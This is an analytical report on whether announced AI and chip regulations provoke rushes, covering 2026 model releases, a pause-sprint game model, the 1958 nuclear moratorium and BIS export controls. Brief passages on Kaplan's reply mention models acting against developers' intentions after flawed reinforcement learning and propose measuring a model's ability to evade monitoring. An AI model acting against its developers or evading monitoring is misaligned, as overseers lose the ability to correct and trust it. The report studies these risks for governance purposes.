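The best-known launches came after the rules applied. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but kept it behind a waiting list until 31 August, when it opened the service to everyone. Several other Chinese companies, including SenseTime and Zhipu, opened theirs at about the same time, after the government had approved them.

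An early launch would have gained these companies little, because the rules did not exempt services that were already running. It might also have annoyed the officials whose approval they needed. Some suppliers instead withdrew products before the rules took effect. About two weeks beforehand, Apple removed more than 100 apps with ChatGPT-like features from its Chinese app store.

### American reviews before release

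The US government has also affected release dates, mainly by holding models back. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. A developer might have wanted to release a model before these reviews began, but the government could also act after release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

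That intervention made early release much less attractive, because it showed that the government could also act against a model after release. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, argues that the arrangement works like a licensing system, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

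The delays contributed to a burst of releases in July. Sankrityayan (2026), in *July 2026 AI Releases*, calls it the busiest month yet for frontier models. A newsletter by codingwithroby lists five launches between 1 and 16 July:

| Date | Model | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | A 19-day government suspension |
| 8 July | Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | No US intervention reported |
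| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), general release | A government review |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta), paid preview | No US intervention reported |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | No US intervention reported |

The burst of releases came just before the EU's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but developers had little to gain by beating that date. General-purpose models released since August 2025 already had to comply, and the Commission could act against them whether they came out in July or August. Releasing earlier only gave developers four extra months to start marking AI-generated content. Two of the five release dates are better explained by the US government having held those models back. Sankrityayan attributes the busy month to competition to offer the right model at the right price for each kind of work.

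Companies also kept releasing models afterwards. Google and DeepSeek each released one on 13 August, and Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models in the first three days of September.

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

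These commitments apply to companies rather than to particular models, so a developer can't avoid them by releasing a model in December. It might still prefer to release one before an auditor starts work. The first deadline had not yet passed in early December. Many releases that month would be weak evidence of rushing, since December was busy in earlier years too.

Staged releases will make such tests harder. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to a limited group on 30 September 2026 and made it generally available on 13 October, so a researcher could date the release to either one day or two weeks after the accord was signed.

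### An experiment with managers

One experiment has tested how companies that use AI respond to news of regulation. *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,245 managers in healthcare, transport and retail in August 2019, all at American businesses with at least 50 employees. Everyone read a short text about the growing use of AI. For most of them, the text also described one kind of regulation, chosen at random. The control group read about concerns such as bias and safety, but not about regulation.

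The managers then said how many business processes, from none to ten or more, they would use AI for in the following year. The average was 3.4. Those who had read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a general AI law that Congress was considering, chose 0.55 fewer processes than the control group, or about 16% fewer. Reading about regulation by the agency responsible for their own industry had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant.

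Information about a possible new law made managers more cautious and changed how they planned to spend. Those who read about the general law allotted 3 percentage points more of their AI budget to strategy, and less to training current staff and buying AI packages from other companies. The total budget did not change significantly.

Lee and colleagues' experiment was not designed to detect a rush to adopt AI before rules apply. Most of the texts about regulation gave 2020 as the date, and the question about adoption also covered roughly that year. A manager who wanted to install a system in late 2019, before the rules applied, had no clear way to say so. Lee and colleagues also don't report telling managers that existing systems would be exempt, and early adoption would not be worthwhile without that exemption.

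The survey reminded some managers only of existing laws on negligence, employment and civil rights, and they cut their planned AI adoption by at least as much as those who read about the proposed law. The cuts may therefore not have been a response to a coming rule. The reminder may have made managers think about lawsuits, which they could face whenever they adopted AI.

The paper's final version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), also studies what managers intend to do. The researchers' summary for Brookings, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, acknowledges that intentions are different from actions. The managers were also mostly potential users of AI. A hospital or a shop can wait a year before adopting a new system, but a developer that waits to release one may lose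 its customers to a rival.

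## Whether an announced pause would set off a sprint

A pause would stop AI developers from training more capable models for a fixed time, or until they can show that the next step is safe. A compute cap would limit the size of each training run instead. If developers know about either in advance, they may speed up before it starts, much as Chinese companies hurried to buy memory before the December 2024 control. This sprint argument has four steps, and each depends on a premise:

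| Step | Premise |
|---|---|
| Governments or developers announce a pause for a future date or capability level | Developers believe it will take effect |
| Each developer gains by being further ahead when it starts | The pause preserves a lead, and the leader can profit from it |
| Each developer expects its rivals to think the same | Nobody can check or bind the others beforehand |
| All of them speed up and cut safety work | They have chips, staff or safety work to divert |

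### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B learn that a one-year pause will start in six months. If both keep their normal pace, each expects a profit of $10 billion by the end of the pause. Sprinting costs a developer $2 billion in overtime and extra hardware. It also means skipping safety tests, which raises the risk of a serious accident. The public would blame the whole industry for an accident, so each sprint also costs A and B an average of $1 billion each. If only one sprints, it starts the pause with a better model and takes $5 billion of business from the other.

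The table gives A's profit first, in billions of dollars:

| | B keeps its normal pace | B sprints |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its normal pace | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| A sprints | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B keeps its normal pace, A earns 12 by sprinting and 10 by not sprinting. If B sprints, A earns 6 by sprinting and 4 by not sprinting. B faces the same payoffs, so each developer does better by sprinting, whatever the other does. Both end up with 6, although they could have had 10 if neither had sprinted. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer gains a lead, and the pause starts with models that are more capable and less tested.

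Sprinting pays here because the lead is worth $5 billion and a sprint costs the sprinter $3 billion, including its share of the accident risk. A doesn't have to predict what B will do, so the sprint argument can work without its third step.

The pause matters because it makes a lead last. Without one, B might catch up within a few months, and the lead might be worth only $2 billion, too little to justify a sprint. If the pause takes effect with probability p, the lead is worth 2 + 3p billion dollars on average, and sprinting pays only if p is above one third. American developers may think a government pause is less likely than that. According to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*, President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks it could help China.

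If a lead is worth more than $3 billion even without a pause, developers are already sprinting, and the announcement changes nothing.

### When sprinting stops paying

Changing one feature of the game at a time gives these results, again in billions of dollars:

| Situation | Value of a lead | Cost of sprinting | Does sprinting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year pause from a fixed date | 5 | 3 | Yes |
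| Auditors catch half of all sprints | 2.5 | 3 | No |
| Pause also covers deployment | 1.5 | 3 | No |
| Pause covers deployment, but the new model speeds up research | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| No spare compute | 5 | 6 | No |
| Cap at a capability level that the rival soon reaches | 1 | 3 | No |

Auditing discourages a sprint only if some limit already applies during the notice period. For example, developers might have to agree, on the day of the announcement, not to increase the compute they use to make models more capable. If auditors catch half of all sprints and stop developers from using the resulting models, a sprint gains the developer $2.5 billion on average, which is less than it costs. Auditors need to catch at least 40% of sprints to keep them from being profitable.

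*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such auditing could work. Companies would log all their computing work and regularly publish how they divide it between customers, research and other uses, and outside auditors would check the figures. Dean and Larsen think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, for instance by using chips outside the company or mislabelling research. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with further measures.

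Verifying the pause but not the period before it could make a sprint more attractive. A lead on the first day would be worth little if developers could secretly keep training during the pause, but strict inspections would preserve that lead for the whole year.

A pause that covers only training lets a developer keep selling any model it finished before the pause began. If the pause also bars the release of new models above a certain capability, a developer that rushed to finish one can't sell it. In the game, sales account for $3.5 billion of the lead's value, so a release ban would leave $1.5 billion, which comes from using the model internally and having a head start when the pause ends.

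Internal use could be worth much more if the new model helps its developer build the next one. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

A developer without spare compute has to take chips from paying customers to sprint. In the table, this adds $3 billion to the cost, so sprinting is no longer profitable.

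A cap on capability gives the leading developer less to gain from rushing than a pause that starts on a fixed date. The leader has to stop at the cap, so its lead lasts only until its rivals reach the cap too. It may still rush to get there first, or look for an advantage that the cap doesn't cover.

### A race model in which delay backfires

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two developers who each choose when to release a product. Quality improves with development time, but the first to release gets a larger share of the market. In the paper's numerical example, that share is 70%, and both developers release at time 0.38 because they fear coming second, although 2.64 would be best for society.

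Qi then adds a mandatory wait between announcing that a model is finished and releasing it. Qi concludes that developers would announce earlier by the length of the wait, so they would release on the same date but with a worse model. This conclusion assumes that developers must stop improving a model once they announce it. Qi acknowledges that a wait would improve quality if developers could keep improving the model during it.

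Even with that assumption, the conclusion doesn't follow from the paper's equations. A developer's payoff is

e^(−r(a + Δ)) · v(q(a)) · s,

where a is the announcement date, Δ is the wait and r is the discount rate, which measures how much less later profits are worth. The term v(q(a)) is what customers would pay for the model at its quality on the announcement date, and s is the developer's market share. The wait multiplies every payoff by the same factor, e^(−rΔ), whether the developer goes first or second. It therefore can't make an earlier announcement more attractive than a later one.

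Qi gives an example in which the wait is 0.19, half of 0.38, and predicts that developers will announce at 0.19. By the paper's formula, a developer that announced first at 0.19 would get 0.12, while one that let its rival go first and announced at the best later date would get 0.21, so neither would want to announce so early. Both would announce at 0.38, as before, and release 0.19 later.

The model also concerns a wait that applies to every release, whereas the sprint argument concerns a pause that starts on a known date. Adding such a pause to Qi's example does produce a small rush. Suppose all development stops for one year, starting at year 1. The developer that releases second then has to wait an extra year for its best release date, which reduces its payoff by about 10%. This makes coming second less attractive, so both developers release at 0.34 years instead of 0.38, or about two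 weeks earlier. The effect is small because, at Qi's discount rate, a year's delay reduces the payoff only slightly. A real developer whose customers left during that year would lose much more.

The paper also finds that adding developers makes everyone release earlier. It finds that developers can all release later and be better off if they can make credible public commitments to wait and others can detect and punish a breach.

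### Nuclear tests before the moratorium of 1958

Countries rushed to test nuclear weapons before a moratorium in 1958. On 31 March the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop and asked the United States and Britain to do the same, but both kept testing. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union also refrained. The suspension would start on 31 October, when he wanted talks on a test ban to begin. Britain made a similar offer. The laboratories therefore had 70 days' formal notice, although governments had been discussing a ban for years.

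| Country | Tests in 1957 | Tests in 1958 | Of these, from 22 August | Tests in 1959–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 | 77 | 40 | 0 |
| Soviet Union | 16 | 34 | About 20 | 0 |
| Britain | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 55 | 116 | About 64 | 0 |

In 1958, the United States averaged one test every six days before the announcement and more than one every two days after it. It held three tests high above the South Atlantic between 27 August and 6 September, then 37 in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October. Britain tested four bombs over the Pacific between 22 August and 23 September. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 30 September and held its last two tests on 1 and 3 November, after the moratorium had started. Eisenhower said the November tests freed the United States from its offer, but he kept to the moratorium.

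Some of these tests would have happened without a deadline. Britain had already planned its series, and its first test took place on the day of the announcement. The United States had also prepared the Atlantic tests and some of the Nevada tests before then. But 37 tests in seven weeks is so far above the usual rate that the deadline must explain much of the Nevada series.

The United States gained less than the number of tests suggests. Of the 37 Nevada tests, 18 were safety experiments, mainly to check that an accident wouldn't cause a nuclear explosion. The largest of the 19 weapons tests yielded 22 kilotons, compared with more than 9 megatons for the largest American test in the Pacific that summer. The deadline gave the laboratories a reason to do safety work sooner, contrary to the sprint argument's prediction that people in a hurry will neglect safety.

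Britain used its tests to develop smaller hydrogen bombs and warheads that could withstand radiation from another nuclear explosion. The Soviet Union tested several powerful hydrogen bombs. Since both sides in the Cold War rushed, neither side probably gained much of a lead.

The Nevada tests also made a permanent ban harder to agree on. Measurements showed that underground explosions would be harder to distinguish from earthquakes with seismographs than experts had concluded in August. The United States presented these results at the talks in January 1959, and inspections became a more difficult issue.

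The three countries carried out 61 more tests in 1958 than in 1957. At the 1957 rate, they would have carried out about 156 during the 34 months of the moratorium, so the rush replaced at most about 40% of the tests that the moratorium prevented. The share would be lower if testing would otherwise have kept growing.

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. By the end of 1962, the three countries had carried out 246 more tests, when the 1957 rate would have produced about 73. This second surge added more tests than the moratorium had prevented. The Berlin crisis helps explain it, but the laboratories had also kept designing weapons during the moratorium, when they couldn't test them.

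Nuclear laboratories could act within 70 days because they had devices ready or nearly ready to test. An AI developer can't complete a large new training run that quickly unless it has already prepared the data, software and chips. It could more easily finish a run already under way, or release a model sooner by testing it less.

### What pause proposals say about notice

The best-known call for a pause, an open letter of March 2023, avoided this problem by asking developers to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) quotes the letter's fallback, that governments should impose a moratorium if developers did not pause quickly. Governments would have needed time to write one, and developers could have rushed to train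 models in the meantime. The GPT-4 limit would also have let OpenAI's rivals catch up while OpenAI waited.

Gans objects to delaying AI because society may discover some harms only by using the technology, so faster adoption can be better if people can reverse it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning advanced AI with human intentions. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gans's objection and Amodei's earlier one concern the use of the extra time, not what developers might do before a pause.

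On 4 June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's condition for a pause is that several well-funded leading developers in several countries agree to stop on the same terms. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) adds that Anthropic wanted a way to verify compliance and warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers carried on.

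This proposal would reduce the danger of one developer pausing while others advance, but it would probably require long notice. Developers in several countries could hardly negotiate common terms without knowing that a pause might be coming, and they could keep training during the talks unless they agreed to an earlier freeze.

Critics of the June proposal mostly raised problems other than a sprint. CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* compares the proposal to a very complex form of arms control and argues that the race can't slow down. IGP's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes the main reason for wanting the option to pause, which was that AI systems improving themselves would lead to an all-powerful system.

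In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a cap based on capability instead of a date. Developers would compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. This is usually measured by loss, which is lower when predictions are better. Developers would agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross it until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. How much warning each developer had before reaching the limit would therefore depend on how fast its own models improved (Pachocki, 2026).

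The proposed measure needs adjusting before it can serve as a common limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, so a direct per-token comparison would make Anthropic look closer to the limit than it is.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in limiting loss alone, partly because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which rewards teach a model to solve problems. A Chinese news report on the paper, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), gives the scores behind this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, while o3 scored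 149. A cap on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

A developer that expected such a cap would have less reason to rush its pretraining and more reason to invest in reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could make models more likely to act against their developers' intentions, and cites evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use the time under a cap to find better ways to train models.

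Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A broader cap would leave developers fewer ways to get ahead, but they could still try to reach the cap first.

Anthropic has also slowed down on its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that it has put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027. Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November, and Parekh says it started that month and will last six weeks or more. Rivals therefore had no notice period in which to sprint, though they could use the delay to catch up. Qi reports that earlier in the year Anthropic dropped a promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind, because its chief scientist thought stopping alone would help nobody.

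Anthropic does not want a full halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposes legal speed limits instead.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees and would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland wants to gain time and convince China that the United States is serious, but pausing before negotiating would also leave developers little time to sprint. If the talks failed, Lifland would restart development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

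The campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty that China signs too, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Lifland also points to a draft treaty, called Plan S, that would limit the size of training runs. Governments usually need months or years to negotiate and ratify a treaty. Without a freeze during the talks, developers could use that time to finish the training runs the treaty would forbid. The 1958 moratorium was such a freeze and began when the talks did, but it came with 70 days' notice.

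### How much faster developers could go

One reply to the sprint argument is that developers have little room to speed up. They already compete hard, and new chips and power connections are difficult to get within a short notice period.

Dean and Larsen use invented figures to show how a developer might divide its compute. The developer spends 64% on research that makes models more capable, 19% on serving customers, 4% on detecting misuse, and 4% on research that doesn't increase capabilities, while 7% is idle. If it stopped all misuse detection and non-capability research, both of which are important for safety, it would have 12.5% more compute for capability research. Over six months, this would be a small gain, equal to about three extra weeks of capability research.

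Taking half the chips that serve customers would add another 15%, but the developer would lose revenue and perhaps customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute. Regular reports from several developers would show whether they moved chips into capability research after an announcement.

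Developers can also speed up without more chips by improving their methods. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations. Some of those were among the most capable models at the time. backslashN sees this as a problem for treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller clusters may be enough to train dangerous models. This also weakens the argument that a shortage of chips would prevent a sprint.

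Others argue that an expected pause would slow AI down by deterring investment. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo that found a 35% fall in patents on medical implants after it became possible that legal liability would be extended. Less investment in data centres would reduce the supply of compute later, but developers could still use the chips they already have to sprint in the months before the pause.

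A sprint cancels out a pause only if it adds as much progress as the pause takes away. If developers speed up by a fraction s during a notice period of N months, they gain sN months of progress. A pause of P months then delays later models by P − sN months. With six months' notice and a 25% increase in speed, developers gain a month and a half, so a six-month pause still delays later models by four and a half months. To cancel the delay entirely, developers would have to double their speed for the whole notice period.

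This calculation assumes that progress returns to its normal speed after the pause. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that developers under a cap would still discover better training methods and could use them all when it ends. Suppose capabilities normally rise by one level a month. A cap stops them for six months, and then they rise by three levels a month until they catch up with their old path. Developers reach level 3 four months late, level 6 two months late, and level 9 on time. Society also has one month instead of three to adjust between levels 3 and 6.

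Larsen and colleagues still support a cap. They argue that the catch-up makes a cap harmful only if the faster progress does more damage than the extra time was worth, and that governments or developers might lift the cap gradually or never. They would also limit research into better pretraining methods, so that developers have fewer unused discoveries to apply when the cap ends.

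## Shortening the notice period

A government can limit a rush by giving buyers less time before a restriction takes effect. US law lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) impose an export control with almost no notice. In November 2026 it did so a week after the press reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to rent Nvidia chips abroad.

### How BIS can act without notice

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not have to publish a proposal, invite comments or delay a rule's effective date. It can still choose to take these steps, as it did before the law existed. In June 2007 it proposed wider grounds for adding foreign buyers to the Entity List, and it issued the final rule, *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports* (2008), 443 days later. The long warning probably did little harm, because the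 proposal described the kinds of conduct that could get a company listed but didn't say which companies BIS had in mind.

| Route | When it binds | When BIS takes comments | Example | Formal notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule, then final rule | After the comments | Before the final text | Entity List criteria, 2008 | 443 days |
| Interim final rule with a later compliance date | Weeks or months after publication | After publication | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | About 4 months |
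| Interim final rule | On publication or soon after | After publication | Remote access to chips, 2026 | 3 days |
| Letter to one company | At once | Never | Nvidia's A100 and H100, 2022 | None |

BIS can move fastest with an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that certain exports now need a licence. Letters suit AI chips because so few companies sell them. BIS used one to stop Nvidia's A100 sales in August 2022 and another to cut short the notice period it had given in October 2023. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a rival can keep selling similar goods until it gets its own letter or BIS publishes a rule for everyone.

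### BIS's reasons for skipping notice

Recent notices usually give only the legal basis. For example, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cites the exemption in the 2018 law and doesn't mention stockpiling. That notice loosened a control, so buyers had no reason to rush before it took effect, and BIS's use of the exemption isn't evidence that it feared they would.

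BIS was more explicit in the 2010s. When it added companies to the Entity List, it often argued that publishing a proposal first would give them a reason to speed up their purchases of American goods. It also warned that they might set up aliases or change addresses to escape the listing.

In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security expressed concern that listed companies could create new foreign companies to keep buying. Its Affiliates Rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, so creating a new subsidiary would no longer get around them.

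Six weeks later BIS suspended that rule until 10 November 2026, which gave the affiliates a year to buy. BIS expected the suspension to reduce licence applications by only 245, but this probably understates the trade affected, since a company that expects a refusal may never apply.

### The rush of November 2026

Chinese companies that can't import Nvidia's best chips can still rent time on them in data centres abroad. Reuters' *Exclusive-Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (12 November 2026) reported that some companies were trying to secure this overseas capacity because they feared a US crackdown. The report relied on three unnamed people.

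These people described less dramatic steps than the headline suggested. A large Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to secure overseas capacity. Some companies had asked data-centre operators about reserving it, and smaller AI developers were considering similar steps. The report mentioned no signed contracts, but it did say that traders in China's grey market had started stockpiling restricted Nvidia chips because buyers expected tougher action against smuggling.

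The immediate cause was a scandal over the reported relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Megaspeed had built data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies.

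Chinese companies feared that the scandal would help the Remote Access Security Act pass Congress. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of restricted chips. The House of Representatives had passed it 369 to 22 in January, but the Senate had not yet acted.

BIS used its existing power to license exports of the chips themselves, without waiting for the Senate. It announced its rule on remote access three days after the Reuters report, and the rule took effect on 19 November. A company watching the Senate for a warning would have missed the rule.

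Besides fearing a new rule, Chinese companies may have hurried because they were competing for the capacity left after Nvidia's own limits. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that Nvidia was limiting these rentals by setting its partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers.

Downing also put the black-market price of Nvidia's B300 systems at $2.8 million. If that figure is comparable with the $1 million reported in April and the $3.4 million reported in late November, three quarters of the increase came before the rule. Buyers expecting a crackdown could have pushed up the price, but so could an ordinary shortage.

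### What the rush could have secured

A company can stockpile chips but not rented computing time, so a contract signed on 12 November was worth only as much as the operator could legally supply afterwards.

The rule applies if a data centre, or several linked ones, supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A small developer could still rent a few hundred, as long as the operator's other Chinese customers didn't push the total over the limit.

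For larger contracts, the 90-day transition, which ends on 17 February 2027, covers only data centres that were already supplying this much compute to Chinese companies before publication, so a reservation alone would not have been enough. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if an operator later switches them to Chinese customers. A company that signed a contract on 12 November therefore had a week to start using the chips, and could then count on only another 90 days.

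Those 90 days could still be useful. If a company had started using 10,000 H100s in time and ran them at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations by the deadline. That is nearly a third of 10^26, and Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train. But the company would need to have its data and software ready.

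A last-minute rush could replace very little of the computing power that China as a whole would lose. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that Chinese companies' overseas computing capacity would grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. If that capacity would have grown steadily and the rule blocks all of it from 17 February 2027, Chinese companies would lose about 1.76 million H100-years by the end of 2027. One H100-year is the work of one H100 running for a year.

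Even if the rush had secured 100,000 H100s for 90 days, it would have added only about 25,000 H100-years, or 1.4% of the loss. If licences and small contracts preserved half the capacity, the loss would halve and the share would rise to 2.8%. By comparison, the memory Samsung reportedly shipped in the month before the December 2024 control replaced about 74% of what Huawei was denied in the control's first year.

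The transition period is worth much more to companies that were already renting. One million H100s running for 90 days provide about 250,000 H100-years, ten times the amount in the imagined rush. These companies have a reason to move their training runs into those three months, so the 2026 rule may cause a larger rush after its effective date than before it.

### What the rule took away

The analyst Sigrid Wang estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*). But if the Institute for Progress is right about growth, nearly two thirds of the capacity that Chinese companies could have rented at the end of 2027 was still to come. The rule would then mainly affect this future capacity, which no one could have stockpiled.

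Some effects appeared within days. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was due to serve ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors the company might need longer to develop a future generation of its Hunyuan model. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres.

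It is too early to know how much of this will last. Operators can apply for licences, and banks may resume lending once they understand the rule. Tencent and Alibaba were describing what could happen rather than delays that had already occurred.

Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent capacity from their larger rivals. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba had already invested in data centres and hardware inside China. Extra domestic capacity will be hard to find. Ho notes that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

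The Chinese government could make up part of the loss by letting in chips it has blocked. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report of 5 November that the government had withheld approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200s to enter from Hong Kong. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so these chips would equal some 60% of the overseas capacity projected for the end of 2026. The government has kept them out because it wants companies to buy Chinese chips.

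### Why surprise is hard to keep

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually drafts a chip rule and then sends it to the State Department, the Treasury and the National Security Council for comment. Officials in several agencies therefore know about it well before the public does. However, BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the 2026 rule.

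Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and meant that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule until the White House forced it to publish. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said publicly that his department and others had spent months pushing for action on Megaspeed and chip exports, and that Commerce had stood in the way. Anyone following the dispute could tell that a rule was under discussion. The Information called it "long-awaited" while officials were still finishing the text.

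Lobbying also affects what buyers expect. According to TechSpot, Huang had urged President Trump to keep export controls loose. As long as Huang had influence in Washington, buyers had some reason to think a strict rule was unlikely. The scandal weakened Huang, Nvidia's most prominent opponent of controls, so a restriction appeared more likely before BIS announced anything.

A government that wants wide support cannot avoid giving some warning. Congress debates and votes on bills in public, and the House vote came ten months before the rule. Allied governments also need time to prepare matching controls. If the United States acts alone, buyers can turn to suppliers in allied countries, as Chinese chipmakers did with Japanese equipment, but if it consults allies first, more officials and companies learn what is coming.

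Buyers can also use past restrictions to anticipate new ones. Morrison Foerster says BIS has expanded its controls on advanced chips "progressively—albeit in fits and starts" since October 2022. After that month's rule, the next four major rules came at intervals of about 12, 14, 1 and 22 months. A buyer could have predicted that the controls would tighten, but not when.

### Permanent reserves

A buyer who can't predict the date of the next restriction can hold a reserve at all times. Suppose restrictions on the product it needs arrive at random, on average λ times a year. The chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Using the earlier symbols, buying now for a need t years away pays if

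(r + d)t < m(1 − e^(−λt)).

With holding costs of 40% a year, a next-best supply that costs 60% more, and an average of one restriction a year, the company should hold a reserve of about 0.87 years, or ten and a half months, even if it has heard no rumour of a restriction.

If restrictions arrive only once every two years on average, no reserve is worthwhile. Each year the company waits adds an expected cost of at most 30% of the price, which is less than the 40% holding cost. Each US rule covers only some products, so any one chip is restricted less often than new rules appear.

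Surprise restrictions therefore work best if a government uses them rarely. If BIS regularly restricted the same kind of product without warning, buyers would keep a permanent reserve instead of rushing to buy at the last minute, and the next surprise restriction would achieve less.

### What short notice costs

A rule that takes effect before anyone outside government can comment on it may contain mistakes that companies must follow until the agency corrects them. On 4 April 2024, more than five months after issuing its two chip rules of October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) corrected "inadvertent errors" in them, according to Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024). One of the two rules, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), itself updated and corrected the rule of October 2022.

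Earlier comments might have caught some of these errors. After its 2007 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote two of its five examples of conduct that could get a company listed. It also added a description of how officials would decide, because commenters had asked for one. It made both changes before the rule applied to companies. Consultation doesn't prevent every mistake, though, and long technical rules often need corrections however much time an agency takes.

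Data-centre operators can comment on the 2026 rule until 19 January 2027, 61 days into their 90-day transition. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres key issues for comment. Operators will probably have to apply for a licence, or separate their Chinese customers from the rest, before they know whether BIS will change the threshold or the method.

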